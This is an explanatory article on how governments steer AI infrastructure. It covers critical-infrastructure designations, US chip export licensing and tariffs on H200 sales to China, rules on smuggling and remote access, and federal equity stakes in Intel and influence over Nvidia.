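# State direction of AI infrastructure: chips, electricity, capital and control

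## What state direction of AI infrastructure means

State direction of AI infrastructure is the use of government power over the supplies that artificial intelligence depends on: the processors that train and run AI models (AI chips), the data centres that house them, the electricity that powers them and the capital that pays for it all. Governments have steered railways, telephone networks and oil for well over a century. They have turned to AI because the most capable models need more processing capacity, or compute, than all but a few companies can assemble, and governments can delay or speed up its construction. The United States licenses the sale of AI chips abroad, China is building a national computing network, Gulf states trade energy and capital for chips, and several US allies pay for public computing systems. It is unclear whether this activity lets governments decide who gets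 AI systems, what people use them for and who profits, because companies hold much of the same supply and make many of the same decisions.

### One model and its suppliers

Someone in Manchester who asks ChatGPT a question is one of its several hundred million users. OpenAI made the model that answers. It is one of the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers. The United States has fewer than ten of them, and China has a similar group. OpenAI rents much of its computing from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell time on the machines inside. Three of these companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold well over half of the world cloud market.

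Data centres have fewer operators than the number of buildings suggests. In Britain, ten operators take 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity, according to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres* (2026). Many companies generate the electricity that data centres need, but one network company usually owns the wires to a given site, and the data centre's operator cannot choose another.

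Further up the supply chain, there are even fewer suppliers to choose from. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market. AMD is its main rival, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Hardly any of these firms manufacture the chips they design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the advanced ones, with Samsung and Intel well behind, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Every processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, which only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply in volume. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, and a few contractors do the rest. China has a parallel supply chain, led by Huawei in design and SMIC in manufacturing, but it lags in both output and technology.

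*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) divides this chain into four layers (hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications) and reports a common worry that several are already monopolies or oligopolies whose owners could abuse their position. Concentration also gives leverage to whichever state has jurisdiction over the supplier. The United States can regulate Nvidia, and the Netherlands can regulate ASML. The British government has jurisdiction over neither company, but it governs the local grid and any data centre in Britain.

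### Two meanings of critical infrastructure

Officials and companies often call data centres critical infrastructure, which can mean two things. It can mean that hospitals, banks or armed forces would stop working properly if the data centres failed. It can also mean that a government has given the data centres a legal status, with whatever protection and duties the law attaches to it.

Britain relied on data centres for essential services before it gave them special standing in law. In July 2022 two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. On 12 September 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. Cook, a lawyer, explains in *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status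 in UK* that the label covers infrastructure whose loss could do major harm to essential services, national security or the functioning of the state.

In *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the UK government promised that the status would bring a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and coordination with the emergency services after an incident. The designation also covered the cloud companies that use the buildings, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but imposed no obligations on them. Eighteen months later, the government conceded that data centres still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience.

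The duties are to come from a separate law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would cover data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts where a company runs the site only for its own needs. Operators would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents, including near misses. Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff and impose daily fines. The same rules would apply to foreign operators that provide the service in Britain, according to *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a law-firm briefing on the legal site Mondaq. The briefing adds that Microsoft wants an exemption for data centres that merely support a cloud service the law already regulates. The Bill had not become law by late November 2026. The House of Lords was due to take it up again on 7 December, Business Quarter reported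 in *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The duties the government lists concern security and continuity, and would give Ofcom no say over which customers an operator serves or which models run in the building.

The relevant US text is Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), the White House presented the order as an instruction to designate AI data centres as critical defence facilities. The signed text requires only that the energy secretary "initiate the process" of designating them, "where appropriate", and sets no deadline for finishing. Only data centres at Energy Department sites, or operated in coordination with them, can qualify,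 which excludes ordinary commercial campuses.

The American status protects the data centre's power supply. The order treats the generators and lines that serve such a data centre as defence-critical electric infrastructure, a category from the Federal Power Act. If the president declares a grid emergency, the energy secretary can order utilities to protect or restore that supply, and the owner of the protected facility pays the extra cost. The order also directs the secretary to authorise privately funded reactors on department land to power AI, and to release at least 20 metric tons of enriched uranium as fuel for private projects there. It places no security or reporting duties on the companies that run the data centres.

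Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 that will require licences for about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres, as Lee reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026). The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its Singapore turnover. Operators may also face action if they fail to deliver the economic benefits they promised, so the law is a tool of industrial policy, the steering of which industries grow and on what terms, as well as security.

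These kinds of legal status do little to change what a country depends on in practice. Designating a data centre in Slough, for example, does not relieve a shortage of memory chips from South Korea. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run and adapt the systems. A country can have full jurisdiction over a building and still lack the power, cooling or network links to train a large model in it. The paper gives optical networks a very large role, and Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells optical networking equipment, though he writes in a personal capacity. The distinction between legal and operational sovereignty does not depend on that part of the argument.

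### From regulation to command

Governments can involve themselves in an industry lightly or heavily. The lightest form is regulation, such as the US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required railways to charge reasonable rates and otherwise left private companies to run the trains. Subsidy adds public money. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, Congress gave land and lent government bonds to the companies that built the first transcontinental line. A state can also shape an industry by buying its products. In the early 1960s the American military and NASA bought nearly all the integrated circuits that US firms produced, and their spending funded the learning that later made chips cheap.

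Allocation is a larger step, because officials then decide which other customers must wait. During the Second World War the US War Production Board divided steel, copper and aluminium among competing uses and halted the production of civilian cars. Britain's telephone network is an example of state ownership. The Post Office took over the main private telephone company in 1912 and ran almost the whole network for decades. Command means officials give the operating orders themselves. In December 1917 Woodrow Wilson put the American railways under a federal administration, which ran them until March 1920.

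The scale is rough. Wilson's government commanded the railways, but the shareholders kept ownership and received compensation for the use of their property. A measure's legal form also doesn't always match its effect. An export licence, the permission a company needs to sell a controlled product to a foreign buyer, is legally a form of regulation, but it works as allocation once officials decide how many chips each country may have.

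The US Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War, spans several of these forms. Three of its original seven titles survive. Under Title I the president can require companies to accept government contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities. An official puts a priority rating and a delivery date on an order, and the supplier has to fill it ahead of other work. Title III provides grants, loans, purchase commitments and loan guarantees, in which the government promises to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. British, Canadian and Australian firms can receive this help as well as American ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title VII lets the government demand information from businesses, form agreements with industry and block certain corporate transactions. The 1950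 Act also allowed the president to seize equipment and control wages and prices, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports that Congress had let those powers expire by 1953.

Administrations have interpreted national defence under the Act broadly, using it for both missiles and deliveries of baby formula. On 22 October 2026 Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence, which made it possible to spend public money on pipelines and refineries, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. On that reading, a government order for AI servers or electrical transformers could take priority over other orders, much as an order for missile parts does.

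The Act's weak point is that most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and they did lapse for some weeks in late 2025. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026, and three weeks later the administration was plainly treating the financial powers as available. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the Act by five years but attach conditions to the use of Title I.

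### Four approaches to public AI

Sitaraman and Parek, of Vanderbilt University, sort government involvement differently. They define "public AI" as government efforts to develop AI resources at any layer of the chain, and find four approaches among the governments they studied.

Under outsourced provision, the state contracts with private firms. India's programme secured more than 18,000 processors from ten bidders, who keep ownership of the machines and offer discounted access for an initial 36 months. This approach is fast, but it can entrench large suppliers and leave officials with little expertise of their own. Under networked collaboration, the state channels public money through universities and research institutes, as in Canada and in New York State's Empire AI. This builds skills, but the networks struggle to match the scale of private companies.

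In state-corporate fusion, as in China and the United Arab Emirates, governments or ruling families invest in the leading firms and influence them from inside, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell public purpose from private gain. Public options are resources that the government funds and runs alongside the private market, such as Japan's ABCI computing system, which is open to companies as well as researchers. They widen access and create competition but require steady public spending and a capable civil service. Most countries use several approaches at once.

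The classification shows clearly who provides a service. It is less useful for understanding control, because Sitaraman and Parek's definition excludes regulation, including export licences. A publicly run machine can also depend on a private supplier one layer down. Sitaraman and Parek report that the designers of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Intel processors because Nvidia's proprietary software would have tied them to Nvidia's hardware. Britain therefore relied on a different American chipmaker, and the US government has since taken a stake in Intel.

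### To deny, to direct, to own

Strategic control here means three separate powers a state can have over an AI system: to deny access to it, to direct what it does, and to own it and collect the returns. Of the forms of involvement above, licensing and allocation mostly let the state deny access, while shares give it ownership, often with little say in operations. To direct a system, the state usually needs a contract or a command, and a contract also binds the state. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, was about whose terms would govern military use of the company's models.

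Suppose an American cloud company runs a large AI data centre in a small country. The government can stop anyone from using it by withdrawing the operating permit or cutting off the electricity. But it has no authority to make the company run a medical model for local hospitals instead of a chatbot for customers abroad, and it receives taxes but no share of the profit. If it buys a fifth of the business in non-voting shares, it will collect dividends but still be unable to choose the model. Under a wartime law, officials could give the company orders, as Woodrow Wilson's did with the railways, while the shareholders kept the profits and ownership.

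The power to deny also has limits, even for a state with a capable regulator. While the British Bill was before Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the amendment, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to the briefing on Mondaq. Part of the difficulty is that models can serve British users from abroad. Ministers could perhaps take power to shut a data centre in Slough, but a model on servers in Virginia would keep working for users in Manchester unless the government also blocked their connection to it.

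## Export licences and the allocation of AI chips

American officials can keep a chip out of a data centre in Shanghai, even when a foreign factory made it and a foreign company is selling it, because US export law applies to the chip itself. Since 2022 the US government has used that law to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy, and since January 2026 it has also charged for some of the sales it allows.

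### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and for which destinations. For AI chips, the main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the dispute over China, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore roughly 15,800 (989 × 16), and the strictest controls start at 4,800. Some slower chips also need a licence if their performance is high for their size, because a buyer could connect many of them to do the same work.

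The exporter, usually the chipmaker or a company that builds servers around the chip, applies for the licence. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments decide, according to The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023). Licences generally last four years and companies leave many partly unused, so the number of chips approved can be far higher than the number shipped. The chance of approval depends heavily on the review policy for the destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, whereas under case-by-case review they weigh each sale without presuming refusal.

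TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, yet a shipment from Taiwan to China needs an American licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over certain foreign goods made with US technology or software, or in factories whose essential equipment depends on it. All advanced chip factories use American tools. The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves. A foundry, meaning a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, needs a licence to supply Chinese designers that BIS has blacklisted under this rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued in January 2025, added a requirement that foundries and packaging companies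 presume an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, an approved designer or packager is involved.

### From refusal to case-by-case review

The first broad controls came in October 2022 and covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China that stayed just inside the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

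Trump reversed his own policy on China within months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, according to Nvidia (2025). By August officials had issued some H20 licences. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP.

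The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between processor and memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newest data-centre chips are too powerful. The bureau reviews applications case by case if the chip is already on sale in the United States and is shipped from there to a user in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from third countries and to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

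Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for the United States. Total exports of a given chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to US customers for domestic use since that chip went on sale. If US customers had received a million H200s for domestic use, for example, customers in China and Macau could receive no more than 500,000 in total.

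The rule also restricts what happens after delivery. Military, intelligence and weapons users may not receive the chips or log in to them remotely. The applicant must tell BIS how the buyer secures the building and screens its customers, and list remote users with ties to any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A cloud company that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before it can pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone the licence does not name. This condition gives Washington some control over what a Chinese company does with its own software, but it would be very difficult to enforce inside a Chinese data centre.

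An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment before export. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time, for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. Meeting every condition does not guarantee a licence, because the final decision is discretionary.

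### The government's 25%

Press accounts give two different rates for the government's share of the proceeds. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* gives 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips in China. That rate comes from an August 2025 arrangement for the H20, which the government had not put into any regulation when Nvidia reported its results that month (Fortune, 2025). The arrangement never involved much money, because H20 sales under those licences brought in only about $60 million. In December, Trump announced a rate of 25% for the H200.

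The 25% charge is an import tariff on the value of certain advanced chips entering the United States. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation of 14 January, imposes it under a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The separate January licensing rule contains no fee or revenue share. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and several other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff, so it falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

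H200s bound for China must first enter the United States for laboratory testing. Nvidia told investors that its licence requires this inspection before shipment, and that every H200 sold under the programme will therefore incur the tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the licensing system bars fees for licence applications. Taxing the chips as imports avoids both restrictions. Importers can often reclaim duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules out that refund.

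On $1 billion of sales, the tariff is $250 million if the value declared to customs equals the sale price, and $200 million if the declared value is $800 million. The 15% rate would have produced $150 million. Nvidia can try to pass on the cost, but to keep $1 billion after a 25% tariff on the full price, it would have to charge about $1.33 billion. The government collects the tariff whether or not Nvidia makes a profit on the sale, and it gets no shares or vote in the company.

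### Approved, shipped and stopped

By May 2026 the US had allowed about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Reuters reporting cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was licensing imports case by case and that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

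Nvidia's sales to China then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales as revenue, or the count is too high.

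On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, or about 26%, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, as are Baidu and BYD, which also received approvals.

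Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The department replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which added significant security requirements. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

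The approval totals overstate Washington's influence over China's chip supply, because Beijing could hold the chips at the border and Nvidia could stop selling them even with valid licences.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies can also get restricted computing power without a licence, by buying smuggled chips or by renting chips that stay abroad. Renting could provide the same computing power as smuggled chips, and it was largely lawful until November 2026.

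The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of helping Chinese businesses get restricted Nvidia chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, according to an Associated Press account in *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (Linda Ikeji's Blog, 2026). Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies, including his own, had wanted to add the company to a list of suspected smugglers. *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why Commerce did not act after a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026.

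Other evidence shows that Chinese companies are using restricted chips, but not how they got access to them. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia B300s, which are too powerful to qualify for sale to China, were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. This could indicate smuggling if the data centre is in China, or renting if it is abroad.

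Chinese companies' renting of computing capacity is easier to see. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for much of the increase.

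BIS restricted renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. About 760 H200s reach that limit, a small number for a modern data centre. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked sites, and the rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

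The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. If a data centre in Johor later gives a Chinese customer more computing power than the rule permits, the operator must get American authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

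The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt but must file monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips.

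### Checking where a chip is

After a chip is shipped, BIS relies mostly on paperwork and occasional inspections to find out where it went. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters would have to report any chips they learned had been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, its chairman, Brian Mast, cited repeated cases of Chinese espionage and diversion.

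One method of checking a chip's location measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. With servers in several cities, an exporter could check that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to Beijing.

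Location checks fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key, and a slow network can make a chip in a permitted location look suspicious. The checks also do not identify who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent a processor in Malaysia that passed every check. They could also make licensed sales harder. Chinese officials reportedly already worry that H200s have hidden vulnerabilities, partly because the chips pass through US territory on the way to China.

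### Exporting the whole stack

The US government promotes some AI exports while restricting others. Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed in July 2025, created the American AI Exports Program to help companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose a "full-stack" package with five parts: hardware, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services; systems for preparing and labelling data; AI models; security measures; and applications for fields such as health care or farming. In each proposal, the companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need. The Commerce Department selects the packages after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office.

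Selected packages can receive support from three agencies. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes and insure investors against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. Selection does not guarantee agency support or chips, because each agency applies its own legal tests and a package still needs export licences for any controlled chips it includes.

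### Dependence or a stronger rival

The programme and the H200 sales share a rationale. Developers who learn on Nvidia's chips write their programs with its CUDA software, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and testing that code. According to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025), Huang argued in August 2025 that American technology should support China's AI developers and so become the global standard. He estimated that these developers make up about half of the world's AI researchers. Kessler also defended the January rule as a way to strengthen American technology. On this view, export bans leave Chinese chipmakers with a large market and no competition.

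The best evidence for this argument is that Chinese buyers still want American chips. Companies applied to send them 3.4 million in six months, even though Beijing was encouraging firms to buy domestic processors. Chinese chipmakers also gained market share while Nvidia was largely shut out, and James reported that they dominated their home market by August 2026. But Beijing's import limits helped shut Nvidia out, so American controls were not the only cause of those gains.

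Opponents argue that the chips would strengthen China's AI companies and armed forces well before any dependence on them developed. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that more American chips could accelerate its military and AI ambitions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later voted 42-2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

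The licensing records support this side's argument about scale. The 879,000 approved chips have a combined TPP of about 14 billion, more than 1,100 times what a Chinese company can now rent abroad before its supplier needs a licence. The high demand also suggests that Chinese firms lacked good substitutes, in which case each imported chip would have added capacity they could not easily get at home. The records do not show what the companies would have used the chips for, and a company's presence on the Pentagon's list does not prove that a given order was for the military.

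The case against selling is better supported in the short term than the case for it. A delivered H200 can start training models within weeks, whereas dependence on American software takes years to build and requires the buyer's government to tolerate it. Beijing held back H200s that Chinese companies wanted, which shows that it will not tolerate this dependence. The evidence against selling is weaker over a longer period, because a shortage of American chips also gives Huawei and other Chinese designers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

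## Government stakes in chipmakers

The Trump administration uses export licences to control where chips go, and since August 2025 it has also been taking equity stakes (shares of ownership) in companies it considers strategic. Its largest holding by far is in Intel, the only American company that manufactures advanced processors.

### How Intel's grants became shares

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to increase American chip production and reduce dependence on Asian suppliers such as TSMC. The Biden administration awarded Intel up to $11 billion, and the company had received about $2.2 billion of it by March 2025, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, a summary of WIRED's reporting on court documents. Trump attacked the Act in a speech to Congress that month, and his administration withheld the remaining money while it renegotiated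 the terms.

In August Trump called on Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his investments in Chinese technology companies. The two men met on 11 August, and Trump later said he had proposed a 10% stake then. A week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered to release the grants in return for about a tenth of the company. According to Intel's notes of the call, he warned its chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reports that the board papers also mention the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers.

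The notes became public through a lawsuit. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors in federal court in Delaware in April 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). He alleges that they gave in to government extortion. Intel's lawyers dispute this and say the company negotiated a deal that benefited both sides (The Daily Beast, *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026).

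Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator, gives the final terms. The government agreed to pay $8.87 billion, all from existing awards, and Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company. The average price of $20.47 a share was below the market price, so the deal reduced the value of other investors' holdings.

Intel issued 274.6 million of the shares when it received $5.7 billion in previously unpaid manufacturing grants. It placed the other 158.7 million in escrow until the government pays $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. If Intel never receives some of that money, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares and Intel cancels the rest. For example, a shortfall of $1 billion would leave 50 million shares in escrow, of which the government would get 25 million for nothing.

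### Which rights came with the shares

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government's stake in Intel would give it no voting or governance rights (GBH, 2025). The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to company information, according to Hindustan Times. But its shares do carry votes, which the Commerce Department must cast for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board does not recommend.

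The department can vote freely on a proposal only if it would breach the agreement, make it materially harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the US government. Officials could perhaps interpret the last exception broadly. On ordinary matters, though, the arrangement protects Intel's management. For example, if an investor proposed rival directors, the government's votes would count against them.

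The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. They cover another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but the government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51% within five years. The warrants discourage Intel from selling that business, because the government could then buy about another 5% of the company, possibly at a very low price.

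When the deal closed on 27 August, the Commerce Department dropped many of the conditions on the original grants. A second Intel *Form 8-K* (2025) lists the changes. Intel no longer had to reach project milestones before receiving money, share surplus cash from successful projects with the government, or follow most of the workforce requirements. It still cannot spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and limits remain on expanding production in certain foreign countries.

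The government gave up some of its power to direct Intel when it became an owner. Under the milestones, officials could have withheld money from a factory that fell behind schedule. The Commerce Department has no equivalent right as a shareholder.

### What the holding is worth

Trump claimed that the government had paid nothing for Intel shares worth about $11 billion. A rally later raised their value to as much as $61 billion, and a sell-off then reduced it to roughly $41 billion by October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. If those values cover all 433.3 million shares, each share was worth about $141 at the peak and $95 after the sell-off. The October value is more than four times the $8.87 billion in grants.

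The rally also made the warrants a stronger deterrent to Intel giving up control of its foundry business. If Intel did so with its shares at $95, the government could buy nearly $23 billion of stock for $4.8 billion.

The government realizes the gain only when it sells its shares. It could not sell any during the first year, and it can now sell them only through offerings that banks market to many investors. It therefore cannot sell the whole stake to a single buyer of its choice.

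### Smaller deals and different counts

Later chip deals have been much smaller. In December 2025 the government announced a preliminary agreement to invest $150 million in xLight, which develops lasers for chipmaking, and completed the deal in June 2026. GlobalFoundries, a manufacturer that stopped pursuing the most advanced chips in 2018, agreed to give the Commerce Department a roughly 2% stake, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Neither company makes AI chips.

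In October 2026 the Commerce Department announced $389 million in equity deals with four more companies. Two of them, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, are developing fusion power, although Mint places all four in the chip industry. The others are Vertical Semiconductor, which works on chips that manage electrical power, and Sibelco, which supplies the very pure quartz that the chip industry uses to make silicon.

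The Journal counted 43 federal equity deals in October, 14 of them in chips. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 40 companies in November and 41 by early December. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) uses the November figure. The Journal's older total is higher because it counts announced deals, including warrants and agreements not yet completed. Most of the government's nine quantum-computing deals, for instance, had yet to close.

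Cato's list also includes holdings other than ordinary shares, such as warrants in Lithium Americas and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the government veto some corporate decisions. A count of completed purchases of ordinary shares would be lower than any of the three published totals.

### Influence over Nvidia without shares

The US government owned no stake in Nvidia when it helped reverse the board's decision to accept Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive. The board had accepted it on 11 November 2026, after reports that he had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.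 Huang said he did not believe she was a Chinese agent and denied giving her confidential information.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him. Trump had publicly called for Huang's return. Vice President JD Vance had also put the president's case to the board, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Semafor reported that Trump dialled into the board meeting, which he would not confirm. He told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

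Nvidia acknowledged that senior US officials had advised its board, and said this made the directors confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Mollman notes in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the company did not identify the officials or disclose what they said. The directors also had commercial reasons to bring Huang back. Employees had petitioned for his return, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% on the day the company announced it. But these reasons cannot easily explain why the board changed its mind so quickly, and the administration's lobbying and assurances probably mattered.

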